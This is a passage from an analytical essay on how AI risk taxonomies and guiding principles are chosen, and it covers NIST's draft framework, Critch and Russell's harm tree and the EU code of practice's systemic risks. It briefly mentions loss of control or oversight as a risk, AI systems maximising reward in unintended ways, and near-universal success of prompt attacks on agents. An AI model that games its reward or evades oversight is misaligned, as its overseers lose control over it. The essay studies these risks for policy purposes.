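| Do they intend to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Are they mainly state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

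If the answer to every question is yes, the harm is of type 6, state weaponization. The 2010 stock market "flash crash" belongs to type 1. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted, and US shares lost over a trillion dollars in minutes, though no single company had created the combination. Critch and Russell fault Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention, which excludes such cases. They describe type 1 as a hedge in case the other types aren't exhaustive. It works much like a residual category, but unlike the label "other", it directs attention to the interactions between systems.

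Each question is answered yes or no, so in principle every harm within scope falls under exactly one type. In practice, half of a laboratory may expect a major impact while the other half dismisses the idea, which leaves the second question without a clear answer. Counting anything short of a clear yes as a no would fix this.

Misuse by outsiders is harder to classify. Under type 5, Critch and Russell discuss delivery drones that someone repurposes to carry explosives. But the tree's questions are about the creators, and the drones' creators wanted to deliver parcels. Read literally, the tree puts the case under type 2, 3 or 4, and the description of type 2 mentions an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. One could count the bomber as a creator of the modified drone, but the tree has no rule for when a user becomes a creator. The taxonomy is still exhaustive, because the case always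 fits somewhere, but two careful readers could classify it differently.

The order of the questions matters too. Suppose a gang writes a program to rob one bank, and the program spreads and shuts down hospitals across the country. The gang expected no major impact on society, so the harm is classified as "bigger than expected", even though the gang meant to do harm. For that type, Critch and Russell recommend professional ethics and systems that predict their own impact, which would do little to stop people who intend harm.

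Despite these problems, the tree is much more useful than the 27 cells, because its types suggest where to look and whom to hold responsible. But it leaves some risks unnamed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the tree doesn't sort by whether or how many humans are involved in causing a catastrophe, and doesn't explicitly address the killing of all humans. Human extinction does fit in the tree, since one of Critch and Russell's stories under type 1 could end that way, but a reader who saw only the six headings might not think of it.

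### What people do with "other"

A residual category helps only if people put something in it. In *Fault Trees*, a 1978 study reprinted in *Judgment and Decision Making* (2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice what a list leaves out. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and all other problems. Participants divided 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start among the seven branches.

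Other participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Removing the branches doesn't change how often cars fail for these reasons, so participants should have moved those cases to "all other problems". Laypeople who saw the full tree assigned about 8 cases in 100 to "all other problems" and about 39 to the three branches that were later removed. Those who saw the shortened tree should therefore have assigned about 47 to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were removed instead, they should have assigned 61 but assigned only 23. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still assigned only about 22 cases when they should have assigned 44.

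Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". They also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. If this carries over to AI standards, a taxonomy with 72 entries for privacy and one for accidents could make privacy look like the larger problem even if it isn't.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, took it as established that the probability of removed branches doesn't fully move to the residual branch, and tested three explanations. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs, as when a participant who no longer sees a branch for the starting system counts a bad starter cable under "battery". The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew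 the tree included everything important. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story's credibility and, in a separate part of the study, observed which causes people came up with themselves.

How best to write a standard depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is availability, a page of questions and past incidents should help users fill the residual category. If it is ambiguity, the effect would be partly harmless, because a company that files a risk under the wrong heading has at least noticed it. If it is credibility, the effect might be worse for an official standard than for a drawing of a car, and a plain warning that the list is incomplete could help.

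These experiments asked people how often familiar things go wrong. A company using an AI standard has to look for problems it may never have seen, which seems unlikely to be easier. However, the company has weeks to work and colleagues to consult, while the participants had only a diagram, so the figures don't apply directly to companies.

### Is completeness impossible?

The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of its advisory body on AI, says that a "comprehensive list of AI risks for all time is a fool's errand" because AI is everywhere and changes quickly. That is a good reason to doubt that any list can name every risk and stay complete. But it is no objection to a taxonomy with a place for every risk, or to a list that names most of the risks experts know about this year and that somebody updates the next.

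The advisory body then gave its own list, which it calls open-ended. The list sorts risks by who or what is vulnerable, under four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. New uses of AI will probably harm something under one of these, so the headings should stay useful longer than the examples under them. But the categories overlap, and nudging, for instance, appears under human dignity, health and safety, and civil liberties.

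NIST made a stronger claim on 9 June 2026, when it announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can make an AI system robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop a system from producing harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon. The proof extends work by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If the same held for lists of risks, no standard could include a complete list.

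Vassilev (2025), a NIST scientist, gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. It follows a version of Gödel's theorem about the length of computer programs. Vassilev considers a policy that blocks an infinite set of prompts, a checker that verifies proofs, and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so for any n the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

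Suppose the checker could verify such truths for every n. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker verifies one of these statements for a given n, and output the prompt it describes. Storing n takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify all of these truths.

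However, these truths are about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. The prompt in the proof also comes from the set that the policy already blocks. The proof doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. For example, a chatbot could answer ten fixed, harmless questions and refuse everything else. A few lines of code would enforce that policy against every possible prompt, even though no checker can verify every truth about program lengths. Such a chatbot would be nearly useless, and Vassilev's conclusion may well be right for one that has to answer open questions. Vassilev cites a public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, which is good empirical evidence for NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails.

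The theorem doesn't apply to lists of risks. Gödel's kind of completeness means that the rules can prove every truth, whereas an exhaustive taxonomy only needs a place for every risk, which the 27 cells already provide. A smaller result in the same paper is more relevant. Vassilev shows that the set of harmful prompts is infinite, because anyone can make the longest one longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it, so nobody could list them all one by one. The critic of the Reactor Safety Study made the same point about accidents. In both cases, a taxonomy can cover every item with a single heading, such as "harmful prompts".

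### What a standard's writers can claim

People writing a standard for the town's robots could truthfully state that every risk to people, property or the environment falls under one of their headings if the last heading is "other". They could also state that no risk falls under two if they add a rule for ties, such as using whichever heading comes first. They could report that the headings before "other" covered, for example, 41 of the 50 risks on a particular list on a particular date. They could also attach a check to each of those headings and say who can carry it out.

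Standards writers could not truthfully say that they had named every risk, or that a company that passes every check is safe. Given how little the car mechanics put under "all other problems", they would also do well to ask companies for more than a tick beside "other", such as a record of who looked for further risks, where they looked and what they found. An inspector who reads "nothing found" would then at least know whether anyone had made a real effort to look.

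## How a short list of guiding principles is chosen

A standard's list of guiding principles has to be short, unlike its risk taxonomy, which can grow whenever somebody finds a new risk. Guiding principles are broad social values, such as fairness, that should steer judgments about AI systems, and nobody can weigh forty of them in every decision. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) warned that the number of proposed principles threatened to "overwhelm and confuse". Any short list leaves out most values, so whoever writes it needs a reason for choosing the ones it includes.

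### Principles, properties, rights and risks

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 10,000 job applications a year and uses an AI system to shortlist some of them. A manager wonders how the system treats disabled applicants. The rate at which it shortlists them is a property of the system that an engineer can measure. A disabled applicant may also have a legal right not to be discriminated against, and can go to court if it is breached. One risk is that a good applicant misses out on a job. Fairness is the principle that gives the manager a reason to care about the shortlisting rate and to ask what rate would be acceptable, although nobody can measure fairness directly or sue over it.

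Governments have explicitly distinguished principles from rights. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) lists nine principles that US federal agencies must follow when they use AI outside defence and national security. Under its last section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Someone rejected for a federal job could sue under civil rights law, but not under the order. Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act describes the seven principles from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines as "non-binding" and separates them from the Act's legal requirements.

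Transparency is harder to classify. NIST listed it as a guiding principle in its 2021 draft taxonomy, but defined it as the extent to which information is available to someone judging an AI system. Transparency in this sense comes in degrees, and an auditor could check it against a list of documents, so it looks more like a property than a principle. NIST also wrote that people often treat transparency as "an instrumental value", a means to something broader such as accountability.

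Rejected applicants would gain little from the supermarket publishing its model's entire code if they couldn't read it or contest the decision. Arguably, the chain owes them an explanation as a matter of respect, even when it changes nothing. That would make giving reasons valuable in itself, but much of what NIST included under transparency, such as the structure of the model, would still be only a means. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), mentions a similar argument that transparency is "proethical", a condition that helps or hinders other principles. If so, one of NIST's three principles is a means, partly to another principle on the same list.

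### From three documents to three principles

The oldest of the three policy documents NIST consulted was the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An expert group presented them in April after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) followed in May. More than 50 experts from government, business, civil society, trade unions and universities had worked on its principles over four meetings. The US executive order came in December 2020.

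At the end of its draft, NIST matched these documents to its three classes, with one row for each class. Most entries in the row for technical attributes fit well, including robustness and security from the OECD, technical robustness from the EU, and "accurate, reliable, and effective" from the executive order. The row also includes the order's "purposeful and performance-driven", which is an odd choice. Under that heading, the Trump administration told agencies to look for uses of AI whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and an engineer can't settle that with a test of accuracy.

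The row for socio-technical attributes contains safety from all three documents, privacy and non-discrimination from the EU, and "understandable" from the executive order. To fill it, NIST had to split the EU's "privacy and data governance", putting privacy in this row and data governance with the guiding principles. The European Commission's summary of the guidelines includes explaining decisions under transparency, but NIST put transparency in the row for guiding principles, so explainability seems to have support only from the executive order in this row.

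That last row has 14 entries from the three documents, and NIST set only fairness, accountability and transparency against them:

| Document | Entries close to one of NIST's three | Entries with no clear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation | Transparency and responsible disclosure; accountability | Traceability to human values |
| EU guidelines | Transparency; diversity and fairness; accountability | Human agency and oversight; data governance; environmental and societal well-being |
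| Executive Order 13960 | Transparent; accountable; responsible and traceable | Lawful and respectful of the nation's values; regularly monitored |

Some of these placements are debatable. NIST's summary of the OECD's human values includes fairness and justice, so NIST's fairness principle covers part of that entry, but not the rule of law or democracy. Human agency, the first of the EU's seven principles, is more clearly missing from NIST's three. The supermarket could shortlist applicants by a fair rule, publish the rule and accept responsibility for the results, which would satisfy NIST's principles, but still fail the EU's first principle by giving no employee the power to overrule the system.

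NIST didn't explain how it reduced 14 entries to three, and its list doesn't match a simple count of how many documents include each principle. Transparency and accountability appear in all three documents. Fairness appears in only two, because the executive order doesn't name it, although the order's "lawful" principle covers civil rights. Requiring a principle to appear in all three documents would exclude fairness, while requiring only two would add respect for law and shared values, which the OECD and the executive order both include.

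Well-being would also have qualified if NIST had summarised the OECD's recommendation in full. NIST listed only four of the five principles and left out the first, "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", so well-being looks like a concern of the EU alone in its table. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) reprints a summary that begins with benefits to "people and the planet".

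Human oversight has more support in the documents than in NIST's table, since all three documents call for some kind of human control. The summary on AIhub mentions "enabling human intervention where necessary". In its executive order, the Trump administration asked for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't perform as intended. That request appears under the heading "regularly monitored", and NIST's table reproduces only the heading.

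Habit may explain the list better than the comparison does. The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues surveyed include a 2016 set of principles from a group named Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, so researchers were using the three words together years before NIST's draft. NIST may have taken them from there, but that is a guess.

The list was still slightly inconsistent in March 2022. In the overview of its first full draft, NIST gave the key principles as "accountability, fairness, and equity", but the section on guiding principles listed fairness, accountability and transparency. A notice about the draft from NIST (2022) also included transparency rather than equity. The overview introduced its three principles with "such as", so the two lists don't strictly contradict each other. But NIST also wrote that fairness includes concerns for equity, so the overview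 named one value twice and left transparency out. McClean, the Avanade commenter, objected that equity is an outcome and that the principle behind it would be fairness or justice.

### Agreement among existing documents

The most common way to justify a list of principles is to look for values that many organisations already accept, as NIST's comparison does on a small scale. A standards body has no special authority to decide what is right, but if governments, companies and trade unions have reached the same values separately, that is some evidence that the values matter. Companies will also probably accept a standard more readily if they have already endorsed its principles.

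Jobin and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement in 84 documents. They tagged each passage that expressed an ethical principle and grouped the tags under eleven headings, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60 each. Privacy appeared in 47, beneficence (doing good) in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

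These figures are the best support for NIST's choice. Accountability falls under the heading of responsibility, so NIST's three principles are among the four most common, and NIST covered much of the fourth, non-maleficence, under safety and security. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020), a smaller survey of 36 documents, is less favourable because its eight themes include human control of technology and the promotion of human values.

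The ranking also depends on how researchers group terms under headings. Jobin and colleagues counted more than a dozen terms under justice and fairness, including accessibility, diversity and redress, but only the word itself under dignity. Choosing different documents can change the order too. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), another comparison of guidelines, found privacy and fairness in 17 documents each and transparency in 15. A small change in the cut-off can also change which principles make the list. Jobin and colleagues highlighted the five principles that appeared in more than half of their documents, and beneficence fell two documents short.

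A more serious problem is that people can agree on a word but mean different things by it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives the example of fairness, which some people apply only to processes and others also to outcomes, including who gains and who loses from AI. If the supermarket judges every application by the same rule, it is fair in the first sense, but it may be unfair in the second if the rule penalises gaps in employment and hardly any disabled people get jobs.

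Jobin and colleagues found such differences under most headings. Private companies wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness or bias. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits to achieve transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or whole industries. Jobin and colleagues also found disagreement over whether an AI system itself could be accountable in the way a person is.

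The documents aren't independent either, because people who write guidelines read earlier ones. Jobin and colleagues found 17 of their 84 documents by following citations in documents they already had. They counted two versions of the same guidance from the engineering body IEEE, and three reports from the AI Now Institute. They also counted both the EU guidelines and *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), an ethical framework that the EU's expert group had cited. Vayena co-wrote both that framework and the survey. The G20 has since taken its AI principles from the OECD's, so anyone who counts both today counts much the same text twice.

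The G20's leaders were free to ignore the OECD, so borrowing its principles can still be a form of approval. Borrowing therefore weakens agreement as evidence that a list is right more than as evidence that it is acceptable. But a list that many documents agree on may not be acceptable everywhere. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, and no African or South American country appeared on its own. The review included documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and found none from China.

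Counting also favours principles that are means to other goals over the goals themselves. People who want fairness, safety or privacy can all ask for transparency, and Jobin and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why it came first. They don't treat a low count as a sign that a value is unimportant, and they call the neglect of sustainability "particularly problematic" because AI uses so much energy. A new concern can't get a high count, so counting puts proposals such as the alignment principle that critics wanted NIST to add at a disadvantage.

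### Starting from a theory

A list can instead come from a theory of what matters morally. Floridi and Cowls took four standard principles from bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They argued that AI needs a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

This framework makes gaps easier to see because each principle has a stated role. NIST's fairness belongs to justice, while its accountability and transparency belong to explicability. Safety and security, which NIST listed elsewhere, cover much of non-maleficence. Nothing on NIST's list of principles corresponds to beneficence or autonomy. These are close to the EU's societal well-being and human agency, which had no counterpart in NIST's table. The theory therefore gives a reason to think their absence matters.

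However, writers of a standard have to defend the theory as well as the list. Bioethicists developed their principles for doctors and medical researchers, who have a professional duty to care for the people they treat. The supermarket has no such relationship with its applicants and mainly wants to fill its vacancies. A utilitarian, who judges actions only by how much good they do, might accept beneficence and treat the other principles as rules of thumb. Floridi and Cowls also relied on a comparison of existing proposals to reach their five principles, so their list and the surveys aren't entirely independent evidence.

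### Law and public deliberation

Writers who derive their principles from law can appeal to an authority that experts and companies lack. Legislators have voted on the rules, and courts have worked out what discrimination means in many disputes. The writers needn't rely on one country's law. The OECD, for example, refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the start of its recommendation.

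Laws differ between countries and change with governments. NIST wanted its framework to be "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that organisations could use it under any legal system, and a list taken from US statutes would have made that harder. Law is also often a minimum. A principle requiring the supermarket to obey the law adds nothing to its existing duties and doesn't cover harms that legislators haven't considered. The EU's expert group allowed for this by asking for AI that is ethical and robust as well as lawful, according to the European Commission's summary.

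Public deliberation suits questions that neither experts nor existing laws can settle. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* points out that definitions of fairness trade off against each other, so nobody can remove every kind of bias from a system that relies on statistical predictions. AlgorithmWatch wants decisions about which biases to accept to be "publicly legitimated". The people who will live with the results have a strong claim to take part. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Response to NIST on Draft Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework* (2022) said that NIST's workshops and requests for comment gave the framework legitimacy.

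In practice, most participants are people who have the time or are paid to take part. The Bipartisan Policy Center complained that the March 2022 draft identified no way for users who weren't involved in developing a system to give feedback. McClean noticed that the draft's section on transparency mentioned only operators and consumers of AI, which leaves out pedestrians in the path of a driverless car. The supermarket's applicants would be left out in much the same way.

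A text that many parties have negotiated may also commit them to little. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, a critic called the EU guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said they ignored long-term risks.

Of NIST's three principles, accountability has the strongest support, because it is common in the surveys, has a place in Floridi and Cowls's theory and appears in all three policy documents. Fairness has nearly as much support. The choice of transparency over human oversight is the hardest to defend, because only the surveys clearly favour it, and transparency's count there is high partly because it is useful for all the other principles.

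### When principles conflict

Even a well-chosen list may not help when two of its principles conflict. The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made this objection to bioethics in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990). They used "principlism" to mean using principles in place of a moral theory, and they mainly criticized the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

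Clouser and Gert argued that a genuine principle sums up a theory and guides action, but that the four principles of bioethics have no single theory behind them and no systematic relation to each other. When autonomy conflicts with beneficence, nothing in the principles determines which should prevail. In their view, a doctor who claims to be applying the principles has used them as a checklist of things to think about and made the decision on other, unexamined grounds.

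Defenders of principles usually give two replies. One is specification, which the philosopher Henry Richardson developed. People make a principle more precise by adding who must do what, when and by what means, until the conflict disappears or shrinks. The other is balancing, in which people judge which principle weighs more in the case at hand. Beauchamp and Childress allow a principle to be overridden only if, among other conditions, doing so has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose, no morally preferable alternative exists, and the infringement is as small as possible.

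Suppose 600 of the supermarket's 10,000 applicants are disabled, and the system shortlists 12% of them but 20% of everyone else. The overall rate is 19.5%, which looks normal. To find the gap, the chain has to know who is disabled, and many applicants would rather not tell a possible employer. NIST recognised this problem in 2021, writing that "ensuring fairness may require violating privacy and vice versa". Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, discusses similar conflicts in algorithms used for criminal sentencing.

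Ranking the principles wouldn't necessarily help. In the 2024 version of its recommendation, the OECD puts fairness and privacy under the same principle and asks readers to consider all five principles as a whole. NIST put privacy and fairness in separate classes but didn't rank the classes.

Specifying the principles more precisely partly solves the chain's problem. It could define privacy as "nobody involved in hiring may learn whether an applicant is disabled" and fairness as "the chain must know the shortlisting rate for disabled applicants". An outside tester could then ask applicants to answer voluntarily, keep the answers from the managers and report only the rates. If 150 of the 600 answer and the system shortlisted 18 of them, the tester has good evidence of a problem. The normal rate of 20% would give about 30, and chance alone would produce 18 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

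The conflict returns for smaller groups. If 15 deaf applicants answer, the difference between 12% and 20% is about one person, and no statistical test could detect it. Reporting the result for a single shop might reveal what happened to someone the manager knows. Applicants who choose to answer may also differ from those who don't. The chain could get better data by making the question compulsory, but that would override some applicants' privacy.

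Here it could turn to balancing and look for a less intrusive alternative. The tester could submit pairs of invented applications, identical except that one mentions a disability or a two-year gap for illness. This needs no private data, so the chain should try it before making anyone answer. But invented applications reveal only the effects of differences the tester thinks to include. If the pairs showed no difference in outcome while the gap among real applicants persisted, the case for a compulsory question would be stronger.

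Clouser and Gert could answer that the words "fairness" and "privacy" contributed little here. Another company might specify privacy as "nobody may collect disability data", and nothing on the list would show that this was wrong. Defenders can reply that a specification has to fit other judgments people firmly hold, such as that an employer shouldn't be able to hide discrimination by refusing to look for it. People who share that judgment may disagree about every moral theory, so waiting for them to agree on one could take a very long time.

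The criticism seems to apply more strongly to AI standards than to medicine. Hospitals have ethics committees and decades of discussed cases that give the four principles more definite content, while a company with a new AI standard may have only the list. Writers of a standard could reduce the problem by adding specifications and the reasons for them, such as a rule about who may hold sensitive data for fairness tests. In its March 2022 draft, NIST wrote that trustworthy AI requires trade-offs among characteristics, but left organisations to decide how to make them.

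## When a selection is arbitrary

Critics often call a standard's list of risks or principles arbitrary, sometimes meaning only that they would have chosen differently. The word is more useful if it means that no stated and consistently applied reason supports the selection. Critics can then point to the missing reason, and the standard's writers can respond by supplying one.

### Four ways to be arbitrary

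Suppose a school board writes a standard for AI tutors, which are chatbots that help pupils with their homework. The members collect twelve possible risks and pick four that every school must check before buying a tutor: wrong answers, leaked pupil data, sexual content and eye strain. Their choice could be arbitrary in four ways:

- The board states no rule. A parent who asks why bullying isn't on the list gets no answer.
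- The rule doesn't produce the list. The board says it picked risks of serious harm, but an hour of homework on a screen doesn't seriously harm anyone's eyes.
- The board applies the rule unevenly. It rejects the risk that pupils stop thinking for themselves because nobody has measured it, yet nobody has measured how often the tutors produce sexual content either.
- Nothing justifies the rule. The board copied the four risks in a seller's brochure. It followed this rule exactly, but the seller had no reason to mention the risks that matter most to children.

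A mismatch between the rule and the list is fairly easy to prove, because anyone can apply the rule and compare the result with the list. Uneven application is harder to spot when the rule contains a vague word such as "serious". The board can read the word strictly for a risk it wants to drop and loosely for one it wants to keep, and each decision looks reasonable until somebody compares them.

An arbitrary list can still be good. Whoever wrote the brochure may have known a lot about children and chosen the right four risks. But schools would have no way of knowing that, and the next board would have no basis for judging a proposal to add a fifth.

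A list can also be incomplete without being arbitrary. If the board chose the four risks behind the most complaints last year, it left out the other eight on purpose, and anyone can check the complaint counts. Value judgments don't make a list arbitrary either. The board may care more about harm to children than about harm to school budgets. The treasurer may disagree, but the board has a reason it can apply to every candidate risk.

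Political choices are harder to judge. Suppose voters elect a new board that promised to stop schools from policing pupils' opinions, and the board removes "hateful content" from an earlier list. The election gives the board the authority to do this, and the promise is a reason, even if half the town thinks it's a bad one. If the board also removes "leaked pupil data" and gives the same reason, that deletion is arbitrary, because a data leak has nothing to do with opinions.

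### The charge against NIST's three principles

The first full draft of NIST's framework, from March 2022, named fairness, accountability and transparency as its guiding principles. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote that they didn't understand why there were only three and that the selection "seems arbitrary". Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford. They made the charge in two sentences, so some of its steps are implicit. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

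1. NIST named only three guiding principles.
2. It gave no reason for choosing those three.
3. At least one other candidate, aligning AI systems with human values and intentions, has as good a claim to be on the list.
4. A selection that omits such a candidate without a reason is arbitrary.
5. Therefore, NIST's selection is arbitrary.

The first premise is true, and the second is nearly true. NIST did give a rule of sorts when it said that guiding principles are broad social values. But solidarity, dignity and human oversight are also broad social values, so that rule produces a much longer list. NIST never explained how it derived its three principles from the three policy documents it consulted. Either it had no rule for stopping at three, or its rule doesn't match its list.

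The third premise is weaker. Schuett and Anderljung supported it with the large research literature on alignment and the tendency of AI systems to maximise their reward in ways their designers didn't intend. They also thought naming the problem would encourage work on it. These are good reasons for NIST to mention alignment somewhere, but reliably acting as operators intend is a property of a system, and NIST's guiding principles were supposed to be values. Schuett and Anderljung suggested "Specification" as an alternative name, which sounds even more like an engineering term. They also expected organisations to find it easier to align a system with its users' intentions than with human values.

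NIST could therefore have replied that alignment belonged in another class. That would have dealt with the example of alignment, but the charge of arbitrary selection would have remained, because human oversight could replace alignment in the third premise. Human oversight is clearly a value, and all three of NIST's policy documents call for some form of it.

The fourth premise needs a small correction. If five values have equally good claims to inclusion and there is room for three, any choice leaves out two. Writers may break the tie however they like, even by drawing lots, as long as they tell readers it was a tie, which NIST didn't do.

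The best defence of the selection is that NIST never meant the list to be definitive. The framework is voluntary, organisations may add their own principles, and the overview introduced its examples with "such as". A long list would also have been hard to remember. On this view, the three principles only illustrate the idea, so NIST needed no special reason to choose them over others.

This explains why the list is short, but not why it includes these items. Examples work when readers can continue the series. Someone who hears "apples and pears" will probably think of plums. Someone who reads "fairness, accountability and transparency" might think of honesty or equal treatment, but may be less likely to think of the environment or of a human's power to overrule the system. The car mechanics hardly noticed missing branches of a fault tree, which is another reason to doubt that readers fill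 such gaps.

The charge of arbitrariness is therefore mostly correct, though modest. NIST gave no adequate rule for selecting its three guiding principles. Surveys of ethics guidelines would have supported at least two of them, so the list wasn't bad, but NIST didn't offer that support in the draft. Schuett and Anderljung didn't propose a full replacement, which they considered beyond the scope of their comments. NIST dropped the separate class of guiding principles five months later.

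### The EU's list of systemic risks

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models is better documented. The independent experts who wrote it published three drafts before the final text, with notes on many of their changes. They also had a legal definition to follow.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it.

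Recitals explain a law but impose no duties of their own. Recital 110 adds examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and effects on democratic processes. It also notes that harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy are concerns in international approaches.

In the table, "main list" means the risks that every company signing the code must treat as systemic. "Second list" means risks that a company must consider but may leave out. "Example" means risks that the text mentions only to illustrate what else might be systemic.

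| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control or oversight | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Automated AI research | Main list | Under loss of oversight | Under loss of control | Under loss of control |
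| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Main list | Main list | Second list | Example |
| Privacy | Example | Second list | Second list | Example |
| Environment | Example | Second list | Second list | Example |

The drafters chose a list of risks before they had a full set of criteria for choosing them. In November, they put six risks on the main list and asked readers which criteria should determine whether a risk is systemic. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) set out the drafters' own criteria in December. Some came from Article 3(65). Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it develops quickly, triggers further harm, is hard to reverse or can be caused by only a few people. The remaining, more practical criteria were whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model's developer can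 assess it, and whether anyone has already done so.

The drafters wrote that they had used these considerations to choose the risks on the list. But December's five headings cover much the same ground as November's six, so the drafters had made most of the selection before they published the criteria. A good fit between the criteria and the list is therefore only weak evidence that the criteria produced the list. This order isn't necessarily a fault, since people can often recognise clear cases before they can say what the cases have in common, and the drafters had the legal definition from the start.

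Discrimination didn't fit well anyway, because the December entry described it as a risk from "model propensities" (what a model tends to do), while the law refers to capabilities (what a model is able to do). Discrimination doesn't require advanced capabilities, since even a weak, old model can rank job applicants unfairly.

### Why discrimination left the main list

In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) cut the main list to four risks and put discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression under "other types of risks for potential consideration". The drafters explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, could better address some of the risks they removed. They stressed that they still considered those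 risks serious.

The move meant that a company had to assess the four main risks in every case, but other risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable to the company and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The company also had to define a level it would consider unacceptable for each main risk, while this was optional for the others.

The most detailed objection is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. CDT argued that the drafters had read the legal definition too narrowly by requiring that advanced capabilities cause the risk. It said scale matters too, because the most advanced models become the foundation of many products and so can spread an old problem such as discrimination much further than older models did.

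The Act's wording counts against CDT on this point. The condition about market impact already includes reach. If reach alone made a risk systemic, the separate condition about capabilities would have no effect, and lawyers usually avoid readings that make part of a law redundant.

CDT also argued that discrimination does arise from advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who use it. This finding is directly relevant if "specific to" means that the risk grows with capability, but it doesn't help if the phrase means that weaker models don't pose the risk at all, because smaller models are prejudiced too.

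The drafters would have to apply the same meaning to the risks they kept. Weaker models can already help with simple cyberattacks, so the strict meaning would also exclude "cyber offence". The drafters avoided this by limiting the entry to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. They could have tried to limit discrimination in the same way, to forms that need an advanced model. For example, a capable AI tutor might infer a pupil's religion from the style of an essay and then treat the pupil differently. The drafters may have considered such an entry and rejected it, but they didn't say so.

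The claim about other laws is easier to attack. Suppose a small company builds an AI tutor on a large developer's model, and the tutor gives worse explanations to pupils who write in dialect. CDT went through the laws that the drafters had named:

- Most of the AI Act's duties on fundamental rights apply to AI systems, such as the tutor, and not to the underlying model. If the tutor doesn't count as high-risk, few of them apply. If it does, the small company must manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tutor's design or by providing information, and it can't retrain the model.
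- The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, and regulators decide case by case whether a model contains any.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", and it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

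The small company would also struggle to find the cause of the problem, because the draft didn't require the model's developer to tell it what checks for bias the developer had made.

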